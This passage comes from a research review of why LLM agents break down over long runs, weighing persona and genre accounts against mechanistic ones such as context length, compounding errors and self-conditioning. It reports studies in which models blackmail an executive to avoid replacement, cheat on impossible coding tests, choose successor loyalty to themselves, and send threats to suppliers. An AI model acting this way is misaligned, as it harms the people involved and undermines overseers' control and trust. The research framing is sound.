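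The ten features were selected because they affect misalignment, so it is not very surprising that they do. Their content is more informative. They concern toxic speech, sarcasm and fiction, but they could have represented faulty code, wrong facts or nothing recognizable. However, the features were labeled afterward, based on the text that activated each one most, and a feature for nasty talk is easy to mistake for one that represents a nasty person. The change is also more complicated than one character replacing another, because no single feature reproduced the behavior of any fine-tuned model. For example, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors.

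The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment, where "early" refers to the share of bad training data rather than the time within a training run. The feature had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the tests still found no misalignment. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A narrative explanation needs this kind of link to the training text. But finding matching passages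 doesn't show how common they are, and these passages are about villains, not failing businesses.

In the same year as Wang's paper, Chen and others found simpler patterns that they call persona vectors, each a direction in a model's activations that stands for a trait such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in the context all move a model along the same directions. This could have turned out to be false, since prompts might have affected a model quite differently from training. The result matters for the vending machine because an agent's weights stay fixed during a run, so only its context can change its character. However, a persona is a set of traits that go together, and each vector measures only one trait. A rise in "evil" might reflect hostile text without the model having taken on a particular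 persona.

### How far a chat strays from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied whole characters by having three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary Assistant was close to the sober end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average for all the roles.

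A Gemma model that had only been pre-trained showed nearly the same main directions as its post-trained version when it processed the same answers. Steering pre-trained models toward the Assistant made them complete "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant more often. These results fit the simulator account, which would have been less plausible if the Assistant had been far from every human role or if post-training had created the axis.

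Steering a post-trained model away from the Assistant made it more willing to claim to have a human life, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notice from the laws of physics resembles that prose, but a reader can spot such a resemblance after the fact, and the steering experiments used different models.

Lu and colleagues measured drift by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each kind of topic. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

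The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. This is awkward for the idea of a slow slide into crisis, in which the accumulated text should matter a great deal. (The latest message partly reflects the conversation so far, so history could still have an indirect effect.)

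In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B began by playing a broker who deals in inside information, and it consistently answered unethical questions. Several practical questions about research and trading then moved it back toward the Assistant, after which it refused half the time to explain how to get a fake passport. The Waluigi conjecture predicts the opposite, that the bad character would be harder for the model to leave than the Assistant.

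If these results carry over to agents, a vending agent should be unusually stable, because nearly everything it receives is a practical request or a report. Someone who thinks its character changed would have to explain why stock errors and fee notices changed it when coding questions didn't change the models tested.

The drift may also partly reflect topic, since a reply to a grieving user contains different words from a reply about code. But when Lu and colleagues prevented activations from falling below a typical level on the axis, harmful replies to role-playing prompts dropped by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. That shouldn't happen if the axis only tracked topic, so topic is less likely to be the full explanation. However, distance from the Assistant doesn't show which character has replaced it. The demon and angel roles are about equally far away, but only the demon was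 especially willing to help with harmful requests.

### Changing what models read about AI

All of these experiments started with an already trained model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the pre-training text instead. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that differed in the text about AI they were trained on. For two of them, about 1% of the text consisted of extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself.

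| Pre-training text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

If the text had made no difference, it would have been hard to argue that a model bases the Assistant on the AI characters it has read about. But the models may simply have learned the answers, because for each question in the middle column, thousands of synthetic documents described an AI making one of the two choices in a similar situation. The held-out questions had no such documents. On those questions, the good examples helped just as much, but the bad examples did no harm.

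After post-training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still made far fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, 9% against 34% when both were told to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. This main result contradicts Marks and colleagues, who cite the work as showing that descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant after post-training. That happened only in some versions that got the bad examples late in training.

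The synthetic documents included science fiction and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, so the results don't show whether stories affect models more than other kinds of text. A model can evidently learn about a character from plain statements, without a plot. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so.

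### Desperation without drama

The research most relevant to an agent under pressure is about emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over 1,200 stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They can use the resulting direction to measure how strongly the model represents that emotion, or to steer the model. They stress that such directions don't imply that the model feels anything.

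In one test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering the model slightly toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, while steering it equally strongly toward "calm" lowered it to zero.

In another experiment, the model had to write code that would pass impossible tests, such as adding up 100,000 numbers faster than the computer could. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5% of the time when steered most strongly away from desperation and about 70% of the time when steered most strongly toward it. If steering had changed only the tone of the model's messages, the idea that an emotional character drives its actions would have lost a good deal of support.

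The text of these runs shows that diagnosing an agent by its tone can be unreliable. When the researchers steered the model toward desperation on the adding task, it cheated every time, but its messages showed no clear sign of emotion. When they steered it away from calm, it also cheated every time, but wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. A genre that exists only in the visible text therefore can't have caused the cheating in both cases, though an estimate of genre that never shows in the text could have.

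Some emotions had unexpected effects. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering toward anger increased it up to a point, after which the model was more likely to expose the affair to the whole company, leaving it with nothing to threaten. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model showed fewer moral reservations. One can explain each result by imagining a person in that mood, but the explanations would be more convincing if someone had predicted the results in advance. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* also found that, as with anger here, strengthening an emotion doesn't always strengthen its effect.

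A change in the model's beliefs could also explain the desperation results. The "desperate" direction also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so steering toward it may convince the model that its situation is worse than it is. In one steered run, the model's reasoning included the claim that it would be permanently destroyed in minutes. A delivery notice written in an alarmed tone raises the same problem.

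Sofroniew and colleagues also found that these directions are "locally scoped", meaning they track whichever emotion matters for the next few tokens and don't store a lasting mood. An agent could still seem upset for hundreds of messages because the model can look back at its earlier alarmed text at every step. If so, deleting that text should make the agent seem less upset, whereas an agent with a hidden lasting mood would stay upset.

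Other models react to pressure as well, though not equally. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a user repeatedly rejects a model's answers to puzzles. The share of Gemma 3 27B's replies with a high frustration score rose from about 1% on the first turn to 34% by the fifth. Of the model families in the main tests, only Google's Gemma and Gemini showed strong negative emotion. This is consistent with Gemini 2.0 Flash's despair over its vending machine, but the narrative explanation doesn't predict that model families would differ in this way. Models from different companies learn from broadly similar web text, so a difference this large suggests another cause, perhaps post-training.

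The studies of small models provide less evidence about behavior. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models, and each responded in the expected direction, but it mainly measured the strength of the emotion's own pattern inside the model. *Under Pressure* (2026) compared calm and pressing wordings of the same impossible coding tasks and reported shifts in behavior, but it used only four tasks. It tested steering on four forced choices.

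### When the persona gives way to plain text

In 2023, Nasr and others asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, it sometimes began to write other text, some of it copied word for word from its training documents. Marks and colleagues attribute this behavior to the Assistant persona breaking down, but a fault in how the model handles long repetitions would explain it just as well.

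Either way, ChatGPT didn't threaten anyone or announce that it was finished. This is a counterexample to the idea that a model's output turns villainous or tragic whenever the Assistant persona slips. A model that continues documents might also be expected to behave this way, since a page filled with one word isn't the beginning of a story. In the vending run, by contrast, o3-mini stayed polite through all its repetitions. So repetition doesn't reliably remove the persona, and a model that loses its persona may not go into crisis.

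### Long runs and early signs

A vending agent runs for hundreds or thousands of messages, while the Assistant Axis conversations lasted at most 15 turns and Tice and colleagues asked for one choice at a time. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests models over more realistic lengths, at points along AI agents' programming sessions, including one session of 9,643 steps. Some models drifted in their sense of identity and writing style almost at once, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. This conflicts with Lu and colleagues' finding that models stayed stable in coding conversations, possibly because they studied short chats rather than agent runs.

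*ContextEcho* measured drift, though, which is not necessarily a breakdown. A single reminder of the Assistant's role largely restored the model's usual manner. But on a separate test of whether the model followed formatting rules, the same reminder helped no more than a dummy text with the same structure and nothing about a persona. This suggests that an agent may regain its usual manner and still do its job badly.

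Several experiments looked for signs that precede failure. *Drift No More* (2026) describes a pilot study of 200 conversations, each with ten agents and more than 100 turns. AI judges marked the turns in which an agent left its task, left its role or relied on out-of-date information. The researchers also computed a score from the model's activations, and 87% of the failures came within two turns of that score falling below 0.55. They conclude that the internal change comes first. But "within two turns" could include failures that came before the drop. The figure also doesn't show how often the score fell without a failure, and if it fell often enough, most failures would be near a drop by chance.

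*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) rejected a model's answers and measured frustration and desperation in the activations on the reply just before the model had a chance to break a rule, which makes the order of events clearer. Each standard deviation increase in either measure raised the odds of rule-breaking by about 31%, enough to take a 20% chance to about 25%. An AI judge's rating of how frustrated the text sounded did not predict rule-breaking. The activations therefore gave a real but modest advance signal. However, rejection did not make the same model worse at correcting arithmetic errors, where a general change of character should also have shown up.

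The closest example to a long run in the work on Sonnet 4.5 is an excerpt from a programming session. The desperation measure rises when the model writes that it has used 501,000 tokens of its budget and still has work to do. This is a single example, and no breakdown occurred, but it shows how a long context could affect behavior through an emotion. If it does, an experiment that varied only length would not reveal the emotion's role.

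None of these experiments varied or tracked genre in a long run, so the narrative explanation's central claim remains untested. The rest of Wang and colleagues' list is the most promising place to start among what has been found inside models so far. Besides the toxic persona, their ten features include ones for conflict in fan fiction, first-person narrative and fiction in general. Many of the ten seem to represent properties that long stretches of a document share, roughly as an estimate of genre would need to. With an open-weight model that still breaks down, researchers could record similar features at every step of a vending run and check whether the ones for fiction become more active before the agent stops restocking or only after it has started writing to the FBI.

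## Accounts that do without stories

An agent could also stop restocking its machine for reasons unrelated to fiction. Its context may have grown too long, its mistakes may have piled up, or it may have lost track of what is in stock. Researchers can measure these possible causes, so mechanistic accounts should be easier to refute than story-based ones. Sometimes they are, but this depends largely on how good the measurements are.

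### Context length

Language models often use a text less effectively as it gets longer. If this causes breakdowns, agents should fail as their context fills up, and agents that see more of their history should do worse.

For each of nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which the 30,000-token memory filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that growing input length can't be the whole explanation.

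Nine averages are too few for that conclusion. The usual method converts the correlation r to a quantity z whose margin of error depends only on the number of points:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.169, with a standard error of 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.408

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.56 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with a strong positive relation, no relation, or a fairly strong negative one.

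The result also depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its memory didn't fill until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. (The paper gives identical figures for this model's average run and its worst run, so its entry may come from a single run.)

A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove much either, because both variables are measured in simulated days. An agent that moves quickly through the calendar uses few tokens per day, so its memory fills on a later date. Its sales also stop on a later date, even if it fails after the same number of messages as the other agents. The two dates would then be correlated whatever caused the failures. Measuring in tokens instead of days would avoid this.

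A better argument compares when each model's memory filled with when it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and o3-mini for 34. The context stops growing once memory is full, so further growth can't have stopped them. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. This counts against the simplest version of the account, in which an agent functions until its context reaches some limit. But a full context might slightly raise the chance of a serious mistake at every step, and a small constant risk can take weeks to produce a failure.

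Backlund and Petersson also varied the size of the memory. Agents that saw 60,000 tokens of history did worse than agents that saw 10,000, as the context-length account predicts. If forgetting were the main problem, the longer history should have helped. But they tested this only with GPT-4o mini, in five runs at each size, and the model's results were erratic. In the ordinary setup, it increased its net worth in two of five runs and failed early in the rest.

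A larger memory makes the history longer and also keeps more of the agent's old mistakes in its context. To tell the two effects apart, an experiment has to change the content of the history while holding its length fixed. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) includes a control of this kind for ordinary conversations. It replays finished conversations with the same user messages to test whether the model's own earlier replies affect the outcome.

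### Compounding errors

The oldest mechanistic account multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one step doesn't affect another, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. At 99.9% accuracy per step, about 13.5% of 2,000-step runs contain no error.

| Accuracy per step | 2,000-step runs without an error | Steps after which half the runs contain an error |
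|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 2 in a billion | 69 |
| 99.9% | 13.5% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 82% | About 6,930 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the formula for the last column, ln(0.5)/ln(p), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They point out that this relationship can be good news, because a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible.

The account predicts that the share of successful runs falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Each run is fine until its first error, so a sudden failure is not evidence against the account. The account also implies that the risk of an error is the same at every step, so an agent that has completed 1,000 steps without an error should be as likely to complete the next 1,000 without one as it was to complete the first 1,000.

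The formula assumes that one error ruins the task, but agents often recover. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, and still completed 20.6% when they recovered from none. They completed only 18.0% when they recovered from some errors but not others. A run needs at least two errors to be in this last group, so its tasks may have been harder, which could explain the lower rate.

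The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success falls faster than the formula predicts, because an agent that has made a mistake tends to stick with it. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. If long tasks take four times as many steps as short ones, the success rate on long tasks should be the short-task rate to the fourth power. For one model, Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33.0%, but the actual rate was 22.2%.

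Their full results don't support the general claim. Under the same rule, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than compounding predicts, although some of the margins are small. On medium tasks, with twice as many steps as short ones, six did worse than predicted. Average success rose from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. An experiment that counted the steps provides better evidence against constant accuracy.

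### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. Each model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

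The researchers scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't count against every later turn. Accuracy still fell as the turns went by, which contradicts the assumption that it stays constant.

To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length explained some of the decline. It fell further when they planted more errors in a history of the same length. They call this effect self-conditioning, where a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

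Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, so length alone had little effect on them, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. The Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim at the right answer more than at a likely continuation, or past answers may have influenced them less because the context didn't include their earlier reasoning.

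The planted errors don't fully explain why accuracy falls when a model continues its own history. A planted error gives the model evidence of poor performance from outside. A model that writes its own history also writes correct answers, which should make it more accurate. If it weighted both kinds of evidence correctly, their effects would cancel on average, as they do for genres. There must be a further cause for the fall in average accuracy, such as the harmful effect of length or an overreaction to mistakes.

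Self-conditioning also overlaps with the simulator account. Sinha and colleagues relate it to a model's training to produce likely continuations of its context, and describe it as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors", which is nearly a persona claim. A test could distinguish a persona from pattern copying by planting wrong sums in the model's context and checking its spelling. The spelling should get worse if the model has taken on a careless character, but not if it is only copying the pattern of wrong sums.

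Small models may repeat a mistake even more literally. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and examines the effect of the failed call's text by itself. Something similar could have kept o3-mini's loop going, with each copy of its sentence about advancing to the next day making another copy more likely. But o3-mini is a thinking model, so if its loop was a case of self-conditioning, thinking doesn't always prevent self-conditioning.

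### When a clean history makes things worse

If an agent's recorded mistakes cause further mistakes, removing them from the record should prevent some of the later ones. This works in the addition task because the task consists only of the text and the next word. But deleting a vending agent's mistaken order from the record doesn't cancel the order.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated an agent's record of its work from the state of the world it was working on. Their agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools and entering a value in each square. The researchers saved 319 points at which an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the record in different ways, and let another model continue from there. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished squares that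 ended up correct.

| What the record contained | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| A false entry in which the agent had set the correct value | 44% |
| The original error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original error and a note that named it and gave the correct value | 66% |

The false entry hid the mistake and even showed the right answer, but the model did worse than with the original record. A simple self-conditioning account predicts the opposite. One explanation is that the visible error was useful because it indicated that the square still needed fixing, and the false entry made it look finished.

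A second experiment used simulated everyday apps. After an agent had changed something in a database, the researchers either kept the change or undid it, and independently showed the next agent a message that the change had succeeded or failed. The success message lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change had been undone, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was still in place. A history therefore seems to help when it is true, and looking free of errors isn't enough.

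These results limit the self-conditioning account without refuting it. The false entry and the truthful note differed in other ways besides truth, such as who seemed to have written them. The models that continued the runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were also much newer than the ones Sinha and colleagues tested, and may not have been prone to self-conditioning. Still, tidying a vending agent's history to rescue it is risky, because if the edited record lists an empty machine as full, the agent has less reason to restock it.

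### In-context locking

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that long runs fail because agents hold on to their first assumptions and habits. They call this in-context locking. Their agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment, for example by moving around a grid to learn how each of five letters changed their score or energy.

As evidence, Luo and colleagues measured token entropy, which is the uncertainty in a model's choice of the next token. It is zero if the model is certain and high if it spreads its probability over many tokens. In runs of one model, GLM-4.5, the median entropy fell as the run went on and rose again near the end. They interpret the fall as confirming locking and attribute the rise to the uncertainty of writing a final report.

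The fall in entropy has more ordinary explanations. An agent that is learning the rules should become more certain, and a run full of tool calls in the same format becomes more predictable even if the agent's ideas are changing. To show that locking causes failure, Luo and colleagues would at least have to show that entropy falls faster in failed runs than in successful ones, a comparison they don't make in their main analysis. They also attribute the late rise in entropy to a different cause, so neither a fall nor a rise counted against their idea.

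In one attempted remedy, the software deleted everything except the basic instructions when the history approached the model's limit, and the agent had to continue from its own notes. Scores were higher than when the agent was simply allowed more steps. This suggests that something in a long history harms performance, but the context-length and self-conditioning accounts predict the same improvement.

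In another of their experiments, they varied the number of hidden rules from one to five, and the share of the rules that the agent found fell from 34.4% to 5.62%. They conclude that agents struggle to sustain their reasoning over longer tasks. But the agents found about 0.34 rules per run when there was one rule, and about 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. That may reflect some limit on what an agent can work out in one run, but it doesn't show reasoning getting steadily worse.

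### Loss of the world model

A vending agent that tries to stock goods still in transit has a false picture of its storeroom. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) argue that an agent can keep track of only so much, and that a small increase in difficulty near this limit makes it fail suddenly, much as water boils at a certain temperature. If errors built up gradually instead, they would expect a gradual decline.

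The researchers tested agents in three simulated environments. In the main one, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. After every step, it updates a written description of the world, which the researchers compare with the true state. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. In the main set of runs, they tested each combination 100 times.

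Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five things to track and always failed with twenty or more. With ten, its success depended on the number of conditions. A finer scan put the boundary at about 14. The sudden drop occurs as the task gets harder, not as time passes within a run, so it isn't evidence that an agent in a task of fixed difficulty will work well for weeks and then suddenly collapse.

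The sharp drop also doesn't rule out compounding errors. Suppose a task needs 40 correct steps in a row. An agent completes 96% of such tasks at 99.9% accuracy per step, 67% at 99%, about 13% at 95%, and 1.5% at 90%. Even if accuracy per step declined smoothly as the agent had more to track, the completion rate would fall steeply. Measuring the accuracy of each step as difficulty increases would be a better way to distinguish a real limit from compounding errors.

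Song and Cai chose the main environment partly because success in pilot runs dropped by at least 20 percentage points between neighboring levels of difficulty, so the steep drop in the main runs is less surprising. The claim that stronger models reach the boundary later also has an exception, since GPT-4o failed at about 16 things to track and the smaller GPT-4o mini at about 19.

Their results on the order of events are more useful for understanding breakdowns. They examined failed runs near the boundary where they could date both the loss of an accurate description and the first invalid action. The description failed first in 71% to 78% of these runs, depending on the model and environment, while the action came first in at most 3%. The typical lead was two steps. In one set of runs, the description's average accuracy fell from 84% to 68%, 51% and 39% over the last few steps up to the invalid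 action, which looks more like a gradual decline than an abrupt change.

This order follows partly from the design, since the agent chooses each action by reading its description of the world, and a wrong description naturally leads to a wrong action. But the method would work well on a vending agent. Researchers could ask a copy of the agent what is in the machine, compare the answer with the simulator's records, and see whether the two diverge before the agent stops doing useful work. They would need to do the same in successful runs, since an agent that runs the business well is also sometimes wrong about the stock.

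### Detecting the onset of a meltdown

Khanal and colleagues also propose a way to date what they call a meltdown, in which an agent starts to loop, contradict itself or invent results. Their method measures the variety of an agent's last five tool calls. If p is the share of those calls that went to a given tool, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H of five tool calls ranges from 0 bits, when all five use the same tool, to 2.32 bits, when each uses a different one. The method reports a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

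The method reports a meltdown only when five calls in a row include at least four different tools, because H is at most 1.52 with three tools, which is below that threshold, and 1.92 with four. It therefore cannot detect an agent that repeats one call. It would also have missed o3-mini's 1,300 messages, which contained no working tool calls. But it might well have raised an alarm about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run. On days when it restocked, that agent checked its balance, wrote a summary, emailed a supplier, instructed its sub-agent and then asked what the sub-agent had done, which could easily mean five different tools in a row.

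This may explain what Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. Two of the best models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks (19% and 13%), while most weaker models had rates near zero. They suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control, for example by calling the same tool repeatedly with small changes. But repeating a tool lowers H. A simpler explanation is that capable agents use more of their tools.

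Comparing the alarms with human judgments would show which explanation is right. The paper describes a procedure for this comparison, but its results table is blank, and it leaves the full labeling to future work. It also doesn't report how often the runs that set off the alarm went on to fail.

Even a perfect detector would show only when the breakdown began, not what caused it. Reliable timing would still be valuable, because most of the rival accounts include claims about what happens just before a breakdown.

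### Whether these accounts are easier to refute

The mechanistic accounts have one clear advantage. Researchers can test them by setting the number of planted errors, the size of a memory or the number of objects in a puzzle. Such experiments have already refuted the claims that accuracy per step is constant, that agents cope until their context is full, and that a clean-looking history always helps. No experiment has refuted the genre claim, mostly because nobody has stated it precisely enough. Researchers can also set the tone of a message, so this advantage comes from the experiments and not from the absence of stories.

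People rarely use the precise versions of these accounts when they explain a particular transcript. They could say that the o3-mini agent's context had degraded, its errors had piled up, it was locked into a habit, it had lost track of the world, or it had melted down. Each description fits the run, but each would have fit about as well if the agent had written to the FBI instead. Such descriptions can be made to fit different outcomes as easily as a genre chosen after the run.

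| Account | A version that could fail | A version that fits any failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | With equally accurate histories, agents with longer ones fail more often | "The context degraded" |
| Compounding errors | The share of error-free runs falls by the same factor every 100 steps | "The errors piled up" |
| Self-conditioning | At equal length, more planted errors lead to more new ones | "It was stuck in its mistakes" |
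| In-context locking | Entropy falls faster in runs that fail than in runs that succeed | "It was locked into an early assumption" |
| Loss of the world model | The agent's account of its stock goes wrong before its last useful action | "It lost track of reality" |

Categories that researchers assign by reading finished traces have the same weakness. Besides running a controlled experiment, Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for cases that resembled self-conditioning. They estimated that it accounted for roughly 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. One example was an agent in an endless loop of reworded searches, which Luo and colleagues could equally well call in-context locking. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging the steps in such runs is subjective, and say this is why a controlled study is valuable.

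Measurements can also be interpreted to fit different results if nobody fixes their meaning beforehand. Luo and colleagues treat falling entropy as a sign of trouble, while Khanal and colleagues treat rising entropy as a sign of trouble. These views are compatible because one concerns entropy in the choice of tokens and the other in the choice of tools. But someone who could pick either measure after seeing a run could explain the agent's behavior whichever way it had changed.

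Defenders can also rescue a mechanistic account by narrowing it. The finding that thinking models don't self-condition narrows a claim about language models to a claim about some of them. This is reasonable if it leads to new predictions. For example, if thinking models don't self-condition because their earlier reasoning is missing from the context, putting it back should make them self-condition. If defenders merely exempt each new model that fails to show the effect, the account is degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

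The controlled experiments are also much shorter than the runs they might explain. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy at turn 100, Song and Cai's main tests allowed 40 steps, and Pakhomov and colleagues gave each model 24 steps to recover in the grid task. A vending agent's run can last up to 2,000 messages, and an effect that is negligible over 100 turns could matter a great deal at that length.

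## Which features of a breakdown each account explains

Accounts based on stories and accounts based on errors or context length mostly explain different parts of a breakdown, so they compete less than they seem to. An account could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling drinks without explaining why it gave its supplier one second to pay. The table compares the accounts on seven features. An account predicts a feature if it implies the feature without adjustment, accommodates it if someone can fit the account to it afterwards, and is silent if it implies nothing either way.

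| Feature | Change of genre | Context length | Accumulated errors | Loss of track of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a run fails at all | Accommodates | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
| When it fails | Silent | Predicts, wrongly in its simplest form | Predicts a steady risk but no date | Predicts failure soon after a false belief |
| How often runs fail | Silent | Silent | Predicts, but only with error rates that nobody has measured here | Silent |
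| Why the text is a legal threat and not gibberish | Predicts human-like text, accommodates the threat | Silent | Silent | Accommodates the grievance, silent on style |
| Why models differ | Accommodates | Silent | Predicts fewer failures in more accurate models, silent on tone | Predicts fewer failures in models that track more, silent on tone |
| Why some runs recover | Accommodates | Silent | Rules it out in its simplest form | Predicts it when the agent learns the facts |
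| What would prevent it | Predicts that calmer wording helps | Predicts that a shorter history helps | Predicts that hiding old mistakes helps | Predicts that accurate reports of the stock help |

### Why runs fail, when and how often

All three mechanistic accounts imply that some long runs will fail, but this does little to support them, since almost anyone would have predicted it. The genre claim implies this only with a source of drift. In the vending runs, the obvious source is bad news, which usually began with the agent's own mistake about a delivery.

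It is harder to explain why agents didn't recover from a mistake that should have delayed them by a few hours. If errors accumulate, an agent will make such a mistake sooner or later, but this doesn't explain why it fails to recover, because checking its inventory would put it back where it started. Loss of track comes closer to explaining the failure, because an agent that thinks the goods have arrived has no reason to wait for them. But the agent also received an error when it tried to stock the machine, so this account must also assume that the agent misinterpreted the error.

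The context-length account is the most definite about timing, but its simplest version is wrong, since Haiku stopped selling before its memory was full. The loss-of-track account fits the timing of the vending runs better, but those runs helped suggest it, so they are a weak test of it.

No account predicts how often runs fail. In the original benchmark, o3-mini increased its net worth in four of its five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three, GPT-4o mini in two and Gemini 1.5 Flash in one. Predicting these numbers would require knowing how often an agent misjudges a delivery and how often it recovers. For example, an agent that makes ten such mistakes per run, with a 90% chance of recovering from each, would survive about 35% of its runs. Researchers could measure both rates, but they would also need more runs, because even the difference between o3-mini's four successes and Gemini 1.5 Flash's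 one is not significant under a standard exact test.

### Why the text is a legal threat

The mechanistic accounts don't explain the style of what failing agents write. A long context or a wrong stock record doesn't imply that an agent will write a demand letter instead of random characters. The simulator account implied in 2022 that a model's text would resemble what people write, and failing agents did mostly write recognizable prose. This is the simulator account's clearest success among the seven features. But the same prediction follows for any model trained on human text, whether or not a change of genre caused the failure.

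The agents' false beliefs explain most of their grievances but not the way Haiku's deadlines shrank, so genre may still have contributed to the escalation.

### Why models differ and some runs recover

Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini were trained on broadly similar web text, so a defender of the genre claim has to attribute their different styles of failure to post-training. There is some evidence that post-training changes emotional tone. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it made the internal patterns for "gloomy" and "broody" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the pattern for "exasperated" less active. But they compared only one model before and after post-training, and they didn't use the comparison to predict how the model would fail in a long run.

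Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after it noticed the date on an email. The loss-of-track account predicts this, because an agent that failed because it lacked facts should improve when it gets them. But Gemini had seen the email before, and the account doesn't explain why it noticed the date only later. The genre claim's explanation is that Gemini was by then narrating in the third person, and a character in a story who returns to an old letter usually finds something new in it.

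That is a single case, but researchers could test the idea by asking some stalled agents to narrate their situation as a detective story and others to write a plain summary, then comparing how many in each group find their mistake.

### What would prevent a breakdown

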